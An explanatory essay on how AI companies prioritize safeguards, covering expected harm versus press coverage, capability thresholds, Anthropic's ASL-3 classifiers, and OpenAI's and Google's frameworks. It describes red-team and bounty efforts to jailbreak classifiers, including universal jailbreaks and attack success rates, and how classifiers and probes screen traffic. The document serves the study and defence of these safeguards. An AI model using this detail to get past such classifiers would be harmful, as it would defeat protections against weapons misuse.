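# Institutions that steer AI safeguards toward expected harm

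## Why public attention and expected harm can pull safeguards apart

AI safeguards are measures that stop or detect harmful use of an AI model. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build them into chatbots and the software around them. Safeguards take staff time and computing power, and they sometimes get in the way of honest users, so a company has to choose which harms to prioritize. Press coverage influences that choice and can draw effort toward misuse that makes headlines and away from rarer misuse that could do far more damage.

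Several institutions might correct this: the companies' own safety policies, a European code of practice, a California law, government testing institutes, and cash rewards for people who break safeguards. Some observers think these institutions make companies pay for protection they would otherwise neglect. Others expect companies to break voluntary promises once keeping them becomes expensive, and still others object that rules about catastrophe don't address harms already happening.

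### How safeguards work and fail

Most companies use several safeguards at once. Developers reward a model during training for declining harmful requests, which produces trained refusals. A classifier, which is a separate model, screens what users type and what the main model writes, and blocks anything in a forbidden category. Companies also ban accounts and limit access to some abilities. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors, calls this layering "defence-in-depth", meaning that if one measure fails, others remain.

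A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer requests its safeguards should block. Some jailbreaks work for only one question, but a universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests, which makes it more useful to someone with a long project. Tightening a classifier makes jailbreaks harder to find but also causes more false refusals, in which a safeguard blocks a harmless request, such as a student's question about how a virus enters a cell. A tighter classifier doesn't protect an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer cannot enforce or repair safeguards on copies that other people run.

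Much of the concern about rare, very large harms centres on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The important measure there is uplift, which is how much an AI model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with other tools such as web search. A model that recites a textbook gives almost no uplift, even if the text looks alarming in a screenshot.

Companies differ in the baseline they use to measure uplift. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes their definitions in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI measures the help a novice gets relative to the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. Bengio and colleagues define a related quantity, marginal risk, relative to existing models and other technologies. If each new model is compared only with the last one, every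 increase in help can look small while the total keeps growing. A baseline fixed in 2021 captures that growth, but it also counts help that a criminal could already get from an older model.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a company's policy calls for stronger safeguards. A safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, is the published policy that links these thresholds to safeguards.

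### What reporters can reproduce and print

Press-salient harms are harms that draw heavy news coverage, whatever their share of total damage. For example, a reporter can test in an afternoon whether a chatbot will write racist abuse. If it does, the newspaper prints the text, readers try the same prompt, and the company learns within hours what went wrong and how much embarrassment it causes. An engineer can then change the model and rerun the prompt to check the fix. Companies get similar feedback when their models produce sexual images of real people. A chatbot's part in a user's death takes longer to establish, but there may be a transcript, a family willing to speak, and a lawsuit.

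Nobody can run the same loop for a biological attack. A reporter cannot test whether a chatbot's instructions would yield a working weapon, and a responsible editor would not print them. There is usually no story when a strong safeguard stops an attacker, and there is none when no capable attacker has tried to get past a weak one. The company therefore has little evidence of whether its own safeguard is strong or weak.

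Evidence from outside AI shows that news coverage is a poor guide to the size of a harm. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared 15 causes of death in the United States in 2023 with their share of articles in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of those deaths but received 7% of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism received more than half of the coverage, although terrorism killed 16 people that year. A harm can therefore be rare and still make the news. But terrorist attacks have happened and have identifiable victims, while an AI-assisted pandemic that has not happened can make news only as a warning, with no case for anyone to investigate and fix. The comparison covers only what outlets publish, so it doesn't show how closely any company follows them.

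Commercial incentives push in a similar direction. Bengio and colleagues argue that private firms have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and when they fall on third parties. A pandemic that began with a chatbot's help could meet all of these conditions. Their own example, non-consensual intimate imagery, gets plenty of press, but its victims suffer harms that the company does not. Publicity adds pressure on firms, but it may not be enough. Competition further weakens the incentive to invest in safety, since a firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival.

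The missing feedback also changes when a company has to act. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) recommends fast response and containment for harms that occur often and spread quickly. For harms that may be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing before release, with capability thresholds set in advance. A company can learn from its mistakes with offensive text, but to guard against an engineered pathogen it would have to act on forecasts and laboratory tests. It then faces what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma": early action may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed.

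### Expected harm and harm averted

Expected harm per year is the sum p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + …, where each p is the yearly probability of one distinct way the harm could happen and each s is its toll. Harm averted is how much lower that total is with a given safeguard than without it. A company deciding where to put its next engineer needs to know the harm averted, because expected harm alone can mislead it, as in the invented example that follows.

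Which harm a company should work on first depends on how much its effort would reduce each harm, as well as on how large each harm is. Suppose Harm A kills 200 people a year, and extra effort would cut that by 10%, saving 20 lives a year. Harm B has a 0.1% chance each year of killing a million people, so its expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, five times that of Harm A. If the same effort would cut Harm B's expected toll by 1%, it would save 10 lives a year in expectation, and the company should work on Harm A. If it would cut that toll by 5%, it would save 50, and the company should work on Harm B. At 2%, the effort would save 20 lives a year in expectation on either harm.

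The flipping point also depends on the estimated probability of Harm B. If the yearly chance is 0.01%, the expected toll is 100 deaths, and the effort would have to cut it by 20% to match Harm A. If the chance is 1%, a cut of 0.2% is enough. A bad estimate would take a long time to correct from experience. At 0.1% a year, there is about a 95% chance that Harm B never occurs in 50 years, and a safeguard that cut the risk by 5% would barely change that figure, but the fall in deaths from Harm A would show up in the statistics within a few years.

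A harm that gets a lot of press coverage can also be a large one. If Harm A killed 2,000 people a year instead of 200, a 10% cut would save 200 lives, and effort on Harm B would have to remove a fifth of its risk to save as many. The World Internet Conference lists misuse and crime, damage to the reliability of information, and failures of critical systems as the most pressing current concerns, on the grounds that they already do tangible damage. A company that reacts to headlines about such harms may be putting its effort in the right place. Comparing harms is also difficult because deaths are only one unit, and a total that includes fraud losses or a teenager's humiliation needs an agreed way to weigh them.

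The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had this problem in the 1980s. For EPA's *Unfinished Business* (1987), about 75 of its managers and experts ranked 31 environmental problems by the risk that remained under existing controls. Morgenstern (1987), the agency's director of policy analysis, reported in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* that the agency's priorities followed public opinion more closely than the experts' estimates. The agency put great effort into hazardous waste sites, which worried the public most but posed a medium or low risk, and little into indoor radon, which posed a high one. Morgenstern's cautions about the study also apply to AI. The experts had filled large gaps in the data with judgment, some risks looked small because the agency had spent years controlling them, and the study did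 not cover how far more effort could reduce each risk. Morgenstern still suspected that money would do more good in the neglected high-risk areas, since the first measures in any programme tend to be the most cost-effective. Three years later, in EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990), the agency's scientific advisers told it to pursue "opportunities for the greatest risk reduction", which is close to allocating spending by harm averted.

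### Five signs of a shift

When a safeguard is meant to prevent a catastrophe that has not occurred, nobody can directly observe how much harm it averts. Even for more common harms, Bengio and colleagues find little evidence on how well risk management works in practice, partly because incident reporting is lacking. Outsiders have to look instead for changes in what companies spend and in how well their safeguards work. Five kinds of evidence can help, though all are imperfect.

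- Staff priorities. A company that moves senior people onto biological misuse is giving up other work they could have done. But headcount measures input, one engineer's classifier may serve many categories of harm, and a team can grow without making anything safer.
- Computing cost. A classifier that screens every exchange uses computing power each time, so a company that runs one for a single category shows that it takes the category seriously. The bill can also fall because engineers have found a cheaper method that protects just as well.
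- False refusals accepted. Blocking harmless biology questions annoys paying customers, and a company that tolerates this is bearing a real cost. A high rate may equally come from a crude classifier, and a better one could reduce false refusals and harmful answers together.
- Releases delayed or restricted. This can be the most expensive sign. It is also easy to misread, because a company may hold a model back for want of computing capacity or because the product is unfinished. In 2025, as Bengio and colleagues record, several companies could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They released the models with additional safeguards.
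- Effort needed to break safeguards in each category. If skilled testers need minutes to get past the safeguards on one kind of request and weeks on another, protection differs, whatever the company spent. The result depends on who the testers were and what access they had. A safeguard that is very hard to break also averts little harm if the model gave little uplift to begin with, or if an attacker can get the same help from an open-weight model.

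A change in any of these can coincide with a new rule without being caused by it. Companies might have made the same change for commercial reasons or because their models had become more dangerous.

### The institutions

Supporters of these institutions often think of them as forcing functions, meaning public goals or rules that make an organisation finish work it would otherwise put off. How much they can compel varies a great deal. Companies began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023, and METR counted twelve by December 2025. Eleven name biological or chemical weapons among the dangers they cover. The other, from the Canadian company Cohere, names malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs. Sixteen companies had promised to publish frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined them later, but no one could enforce the promise. METR's *Frontier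 AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, listed six signatories that had still not produced one in late 2025.

The European code and the California act are both backed by legal duties. The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how companies can meet their EU AI Act duties on systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act binds companies either way. According to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a briefing from a British research institute, the European Commission's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires large developers to write and publish a framework and, in a clause that METR quotes, to "implement" and "comply with" it.

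| Institution | Who runs it | Since | Harms it names | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | Each AI company | September 2023 | Mostly CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research | Nothing from outside; the company can revise its own policy |
| EU code of practice | European Commission, with companies that choose to sign | 2025 | Systemic risks: CBRN, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Measurable risk tiers from signatories; the Commission enforces the AI Act behind the code |
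| SB 53 | State of California | January 2026 | Catastrophic risk | A published framework, compliance with it, and incident reports |
| Government testing institutes | National governments, for example the UK AI Security Institute | 2023 | Chiefly chemical and biological misuse, cyberattacks and loss of control | Little by themselves; they rely mainly on access that companies agree to give |
| Jailbreak bounties | AI companies, sometimes through outside platforms | 2024 | Chiefly biological and cyber misuse | Nothing; they pay people who report a working jailbreak |

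## The view that capability thresholds make companies fund neglected safeguards

Few customers ask for a chatbot that is harder to misuse for biological weapons, and reporters cannot check whether a chatbot has that protection. Supporters of capability thresholds expect companies to underfund it unless they make it a condition of something they badly want, such as their next product launch. A company that has publicly promised not to release a model with a certain capability without a certain safeguard must finish the safeguard before release or explain why it broke its promise. The prospect of that embarrassment can motivate companies to work on the safeguard, as headlines motivate them to work on offensive text.

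The most detailed evidence for this view comes from Anthropic. In May 2025 the company released a model under its stricter safeguards for the first time, and it has since published figures on how well they worked and what they cost.

### How a threshold works

A company starts with a threat model, which describes who might do harm, how they would do it, and where a model's help would matter. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) focuses on people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make and use CBRN weapons. After consulting specialists from the consultancy Deloitte and the biosecurity group SecureBio, among others, the company concluded that such projects take a long time, demand skill and often fail at one or two difficult steps. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that a novice would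 need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. On that assumption, the main danger is a universal jailbreak, and a single leaked fact matters much less.

The company then tests whether its model could give that kind of help. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, along with the best supporting software available, to see what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model and decides in advance what score would suggest the model has reached the threshold. Slower studies, such as laboratory trials, can follow. OpenAI treats each result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

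At OpenAI, staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, that it has not, or that the question needs more research. Top management accepts or rejects the group's advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Outside experts may give an opinion but have no vote.

If the model has crossed the threshold, engineers have to show that their safeguards reduce the risk enough. They can argue that the model resists jailbreaks, that monitoring will catch a malicious user in time, or that only trustworthy people will have access. OpenAI has two levels. The safeguards must be ready before the company releases a model that reaches "High", and while it is still developing one that reaches "Critical".

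When a capability threshold requires a safeguard, the people launching the product need that safeguard too. Otherwise, a safety team that wants another month of work must persuade colleagues to delay the product because of a harm nobody has seen. Anthropic's 2025 rule also covered uncertain cases. When it released the model, Anthropic said the stricter standard applied to any model it had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below the threshold. The company therefore could not put off the safeguards because it lacked proof that a model had crossed the threshold.

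### Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3

Anthropic called its baseline protections AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) and its stricter ones ASL-3. ASL-3 includes deployment measures that make a model harder to misuse and security measures that protect its weights, or parameters, from thieves, who could run a copy without the safeguards.

Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the CBRN threshold to need only ASL-2 protections. But that model had improved on tests related to biological weapons, so the company decided to put ASL-3 protections on its next frontier model whether or not its test results required them. It wanted the safeguards in place before it needed them and expected to spend time fixing them. The next model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better on some of the tests, and some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried.

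When Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not shown that the model had crossed the threshold but could no longer rule it out. It reserved the right to remove the protections if further tests were reassuring. In a review of its policy nine months later, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not make a strong case that the risk was low, but it had no strong case that the risk was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models came out before such studies could finish.

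Supporters of thresholds find this case persuasive because the company spent money on protection even though there had been no attack for reporters to write about and no proof of danger for a regulator to act on. A sceptic can reply that if Opus 4 gave novices little uplift, the money bought little protection.

The threshold covers all four kinds of CBRN weapon, but the new classifiers at first dealt only with biological weapons. Slower, more powerful classifiers searched past conversations for jailbreaks that the live classifiers had missed. Outside firms watched internet forums and black markets for jailbreaks being sold, and testers could earn a bounty for reporting a jailbreak. Scientists with a legitimate need could apply for an exemption.

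Anthropic's policy required protections "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. In its safeguards report, Anthropic interpreted this to mean identifying the most likely ways a model could help someone build such a weapon and putting significant obstacles in the way. It rejected a stricter reading, which would have required safeguards to cover every path or work every time, because the burden would have been out of proportion to the benefits. This interpretation is defensible, but Anthropic wrote the standard, interpreted it and judged that it had met it.

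The same report gives an unusually concrete estimate of the remaining risk. Anthropic expected a publicly known universal jailbreak that left most of the model's ability intact to be available one day in every five to ten, or less often. It acknowledged that protection was weaker against people who needed only a little help, and against kinds of weapon it had not planned for.

Before the release, the classifiers blocked all the material from an internal trial on planning a biological attack and 99.7% of about 10,000 disguised versions of 25 harmful biology questions. Anthropic also tested how fast it could repair a classifier. Retraining on newly reported attacks cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%, but it raised false refusals on a set of graduate-level biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Few customers ask questions like these, but a classifier that blocks one in five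 is a serious nuisance for those who do.

### What the classifiers do and what they cost

The live classifiers came out of research at Anthropic, described by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary English about what the model may and may not discuss. The rules allow it to explain high-school chemistry, for example, but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote example questions and answers on both sides of the line. The researchers produced more examples by translating and rephrasing these and adding known jailbreak techniques, then trained two classifiers on the result. One reads the user's prompt, and the other reads the answer as the main model writes it. The second classifier updates its estimate of harm after every word or part of a word and cuts the answer off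 if the estimate gets too high. To cover a new danger, staff can edit the rules and generate new examples.

The first of the two systems that Sharma and colleagues tested was a cautious prototype. They invited 405 people to try to make it answer ten forbidden CBRN questions, and about 183 took an active part. The participants spent more than 3,000 hours on this, with a best estimate of 4,720. None submitted a jailbreak that got at least half the detail of an unprotected model on all ten questions. When answers had to be about as detailed as an unprotected model's, the most successful participant got six of the ten across all attempts. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so no company could have sold it.

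The second system was built for practical use and covered only chemical weapons. The researchers attacked it with automated jailbreaks, including a kind that was not in the classifiers' training data. Anthropic reported that the classifiers cut the attacks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They raised the refusal rate on ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000, and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. A similar system that covered all CBRN weapons refused about 1.74% of traffic. The paper therefore shows that strong protection and low overhead are each possible, but the system that withstood thousands of hours of human attack was a different one with higher overhead.

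Sharma and colleagues also gave an illustration, not an estimate, of how partial protection could stop a long project. Suppose a weapon takes N steps, and at each one the attacker needs a detailed answer and has a 60% chance of getting it, roughly the best participant's success rate. The chance of getting all the answers is 0.6ᴺ, which is about 8% for five steps and 0.6% for ten. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult. An attacker who can fill in a missing step from a textbook, or who finds one jailbreak that works on everything, has much better odds.

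A year later, the same safeguard needed far less compute. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared a version of the 2025 design with three successors in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). They first replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads the question and answer together, which was harder to fool but used more compute. Next they added a small classifier to screen all traffic and pass on only what looked suspicious. In the final system, a "linear probe" does the screening. It takes numbers that the main model has already computed while writing its answer, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds them up, which takes almost no extra compute. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

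| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found by human testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers (2025 design) | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 attempts |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 attempts |
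| Linear probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 attempts |

A serious weakness here means an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious weakness, but no jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions at that level. At the 2025 design's rate, they would have found about four serious weaknesses in that many attempts, so the result is encouraging but could be partly luck. The third system also did well against the hired testers, but experts outside the bounty programme later found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

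In *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, Anthropic reported that the system needed about 1% more computing and refused 87% fewer harmless queries. The 87% figure compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper. The fall is about a third when compared with the version of the 2025 design in the table, which refused 0.073%.

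Supporters of thresholds can also argue from these numbers that a neglected safeguard can look impractical only because nobody has tried to reduce its overhead. Managers who saw a prototype that refused 44% of traffic might reasonably have cancelled the project, but a company that had tied its next launch to the result had a reason to keep engineers on it. Once the overhead had fallen to about 1%, the company had little reason to remove the safeguard. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped other promises in a February 2026 rewrite but still commits the company to classifiers at least as robust as the first ones.

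### An account from inside Anthropic

The published figures cannot show what Anthropic would have done without a policy. The most direct testimony comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on its policy, and he led the 2026 rewrite. In February 2026 he wrote, in a personal capacity, that for a few dangerous uses Anthropic had reached a level of jailbreak resistance it would not have reached without something very like the policy.

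Karnofsky thought the policy was much of the reason researchers worked on the classifiers at all, but he thought its role in coordination mattered even more. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the systems that serve customers, keep those systems fast and cheap to run, and update them whenever the classifiers changed. Other staff had to answer customers whose harmless work had been blocked and decide who should get an exemption. The companies that offer Claude on their own platforms had to run the same classifiers. These jobs fell to people in different departments, with different managers and different opinions about what was dangerous, and most of them had other priorities. Karnofsky thought that some would normally have made the effort and others would not, leaving the protection weak because an attacker needs only one gap.

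The policy gave all of them the same public goal. The official responsible for it, the Responsible Scaling Officer, took part in decisions across the company that could affect it. The public safeguards report also influenced decisions, because when staff considered weakening a classifier or granting an exemption, someone would often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

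Some earlier evidence supports Karnofsky. In their January 2025 paper, a year before the rewrite, Sharma and colleagues described their work as part of Anthropic's commitments under the policy. But they were Anthropic employees, and no outsider has compared the company with a similar one that had no policy. Karnofsky was assessing an idea he had helped create, at a company that employs him. He was also defending a new version that kept public goals but dropped the promise to pause if the company missed them. Praising the old policy's effect on jailbreaks and criticizing its rigidity both helped him defend the new one.

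His doubts still deserve attention because they count against the success he was claiming. He was "pretty uncertain" whether protection against jailbreaks had been worth all the energy it received. He did not count chemical and biological attacks by novices among the very worst risks from AI. He also asked whether very strong protection on a few topics was better than moderate protection on many. The answer depends on whether most of the preventable harm would come from biological weapons or from many kinds of misuse.

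Karnofsky was less positive about security. Anthropic says ASL-3 came with more than 100 new security controls. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The weights are very large files, so a thief would need a long time to copy them, and the company would have a better chance of noticing. In its standard, Anthropic had expected 5–10% of employees to work on security. In May 2025, 5.2% did, including those in "security-adjacent" roles.

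Karnofsky thought the policy had strengthened the security team, which he welcomed, and had focused it on protecting the weights, which he was less sure about. He worried that Anthropic had put too little into dull, general improvements that would help against many kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some believed it called for protection against theft by skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others assumed a lower standard, which he thought Anthropic would probably have met without the limits on outgoing data.

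Karnofsky concluded that a forcing function works best when the goal is ambitious but achievable. Resistance to jailbreaks met that description, but the security standard did not, on either reading. His account also suggests that a threshold can free a company from following the news but may lead staff to follow the policy's wording just as closely, so a badly chosen goal will pull them away from better work.

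### How OpenAI and Google choose what to guard against

A threshold can only help with harms that a company chooses to list. OpenAI has been the most explicit about how it chooses. Its framework covers "severe harm", defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI acknowledged that many risks fall below this level and said it had set the bar high so that the worst ones "receive attention commensurate with their magnitude", which is close to a promise to correct for press coverage. It applies the same reasoning within its biological and chemical category, testing biological abilities first because their potential harm is greater.

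To become a "tracked" category, with thresholds and required safeguards, a risk has to meet five criteria:

- There is a plausible way for AI to cause severe harm.
- OpenAI can measure the relevant ability.
- The harm would be severe by the definition above.
- The harm would be new, in the sense that nobody could bring it about in the same way with the tools available in 2021.
- The harm would be immediate, or impossible to remedy.

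The requirement that a harm be new suits the goal of averting harm, but other criteria fit expected harm less well, because a risk can be large but hard to measure, and a harm that builds up slowly can do as much damage as a sudden one. The framework has no rule for combining probability with size, and its definition of severe harm does not specify a time period or whether separate incidents add up. Ten thousand deaths in one attack clearly meet the definition, but it is less clear whether the same number spread across ten thousand unconnected incidents would.

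When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it kept biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself as tracked categories. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research subjects, partly because so much of the relevant information is classified that the company cannot study the risk properly on its own. It dropped persuasion from the framework.

Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion. Fortune (2025) reported that, under the earlier rules, OpenAI had said it would not release a model above medium risk, so a higher persuasion rating could have delayed a product. OpenAI instead said that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. The company still banned the use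 of its products for political manipulation and continued to investigate influence operations. The timing fits both OpenAI's explanation and a wish to avoid delays. Fortune found that some safety experts welcomed the revision's clearer categories, while others were worried by the changes.

Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later, when the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework added a threshold for harmful manipulation. The threshold applies to models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. Yet Google DeepMind (2025) described its aim in almost the same terms as OpenAI, as addressing risks "in proportion to their severity". In April 2026 the company added a new kind of threshold, the "tracked capability level", in some areas.

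So two companies with nearly the same stated principle reached opposite decisions about the same risk within half a year. The principle does not determine which harms belong on the list, because that depends heavily on what a company is willing to count and how it measures it. The frameworks agree much more about biology, which METR found in nearly all of them. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the companies borrow from one another. OpenAI based its five criteria partly on a framework from Meta, and it noted that its internal reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's.

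Supporters see other companies' borrowing from Anthropic as another success. Anthropic pointed out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that some companies later built classifiers for biological weapons like the ones it had made for ASL-3. OpenAI first treated a model, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology in July 2025, two months after the release of Opus 4. GPT-5 received the same rating in August. OpenAI's threshold, like Anthropic's, led to safeguards as a precaution, without definite evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

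### The five signs at each company

The ratings below apply to the evidence connected with each company's framework. "Strong" means the evidence includes a measurement of what a safeguard costs or how well it works in a category the framework names. "Moderate" means the company took a concrete step but the evidence includes no such measurement. "Weak" means the evidence is mainly a commitment or results that do not separate one kind of harm from another.

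| Sign | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff priorities | Moderate | Weak | Weak |
| Computing cost | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
| False refusals accepted | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Releases delayed or restricted | Moderate | Moderate | Weak |
| Effort needed to break safeguards | Strong | Weak | Weak |

Anthropic gets only a moderate rating for staff because the 5.2% figure covers only security at a single point in time. Karnofsky's account suggests that priorities shifted, but it includes no numbers. The company's rating for the effort needed to break its safeguards applies only to CBRN weapons, the one risk that Anthropic says its ASL-3 deployment measures aimed to address.

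OpenAI spends computing power specifically on biology. Cunningham and colleagues, comparing OpenAI's system with their own, noted that it uses a fast classifier to check whether a conversation concerns biology and, if it does, runs another that uses more computing power. OpenAI's published claims about false refusals are broader. In a safety summary for GPT-6 Astra, its 2026 model, OpenAI reported that the model handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessor and refused fewer harmless ones. These results do not show which categories of harm received the most effort.

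Google DeepMind's ratings are low because a framework only states what a company intends to do. The manipulation threshold shows the company is willing to name a risk that OpenAI dropped, but the company doesn't have to spend anything on a threshold until a model comes close to it.

None of the three companies provides a clear case of a threshold stopping a launch. Anthropic released Opus 4 in a restricted version for most users, with exemptions for people it had vetted. OpenAI's 2025 framework called for halting development at the Critical level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model for cybersecurity and released it after extra safety work.

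## The view that voluntary thresholds give way when they become costly

A company that sets its own capability threshold also decides what the threshold means, whether a model has reached it and when to amend it. Sceptics expect the company to use these powers once keeping to a threshold would mean giving up a product or falling behind competitors. The safeguards on Claude Opus 4 do not reassure them, because the burden was manageable for Anthropic. They want to know what a company would do if it had to stop building new models until a required safeguard was ready.

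### The sceptics' argument

Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), compared five companies' frameworks with risk management in older industries. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligent AI, published the comparison, but they spoke only for themselves. None of the five companies stated how much remaining risk it would accept or explained how it would estimate that risk. The companies listed the dangers they could foresee and planned for those. NASA, by contrast, often publishes both its estimate of the chance of catastrophic failure and the level of risk at which it would halt.

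Without such numbers, outsiders cannot calculate expected harm, and a company never has to announce that the risk is too high. Collman and colleagues suspected that companies preferred this because an honest total would discourage investors and make policymakers question whether the companies should be allowed to exist. They also noticed that by March 2025 Anthropic had removed its 2023 promise to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause in training. It still promised to pause if its safeguards were not ready.

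Their claim about jailbreaks has held up less well. They wrote that protections tend to fail within days or minutes of a release, and they saw no reason in principle for that to change. Hired testers later had little success against Anthropic's newest classifiers.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, applied a similar argument to Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He thought the old safety levels existed to make Anthropic keep its word even when that went against its interests, or at least admit that it had not. He called the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". His main objection was that Anthropic could now release a model without first meeting any fixed standard. The policy refers to a "strong argument" that the risk is low, but Anthropic judges its own arguments, and Mowshowitz expected a company that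 badly wanted to release a model to find its own argument convincing. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer must still approve releases and so can block a model, but no preset test requires the officer to do so.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures that kept risks "below acceptable levels". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) turned some of the old commitments into company plans, which Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its rivals do. It turned the more demanding ones into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic supports but does not promise to follow alone.

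| Subject | Before the rewrite | After the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers for biological and chemical weapons | Required under ASL-3 | Still required, at least as robust as the first ones |
| Existing security controls | Required under ASL-3 | Still required |
| Protecting model weights from state-level thieves | Expected at the next safety level | A recommendation for the industry |
| Pausing when safeguards are not ready | Promised, with an exception in a footnote | Promised only if Anthropic has a clear lead or all close rivals have strong safeguards |
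| Showing that the risks of automated AI research are acceptable | Promised once a model could do an entry-level researcher's job | No longer promised |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Part of the CBRN threshold | No longer covered |
| Reporting on overall risk | Reports on particular models and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, including some internal models |

Anthropic kept the safeguards it had already built and withdrew promises about ones it had not built, which is close to what the sceptics predicted. The classifiers had become cheap to run by the time of the rewrite, while protection against state-backed thieves would have been extremely expensive. A voluntary threshold may therefore have a lasting effect if engineers can make the safeguard cheaper before the company reconsiders its promise.

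Anthropic had also narrowed an earlier requirement at a convenient time. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3, it amended the security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the weights. Until then, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic explained that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than a theft to cause this. The explanation is reasonable, but Anthropic offered it just as the stricter standard was about to apply.

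### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic argued that three problems had combined: it could not show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold, American politics had turned against regulation, and the next safety levels might require more than one company could achieve. It cited the research organisation RAND, which had found that its own highest security level for model weights was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have made its next safety levels easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose. It also argued that if careful companies paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

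Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) discusses the effect on staff more openly. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky could see no way to protect the model weights from state-backed attackers by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting it severely enough to have a similar effect. If staff declared that a model had crossed a threshold, they could badly damage the company with little visible benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the dangerous abilities or that the safeguards were on track, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments.

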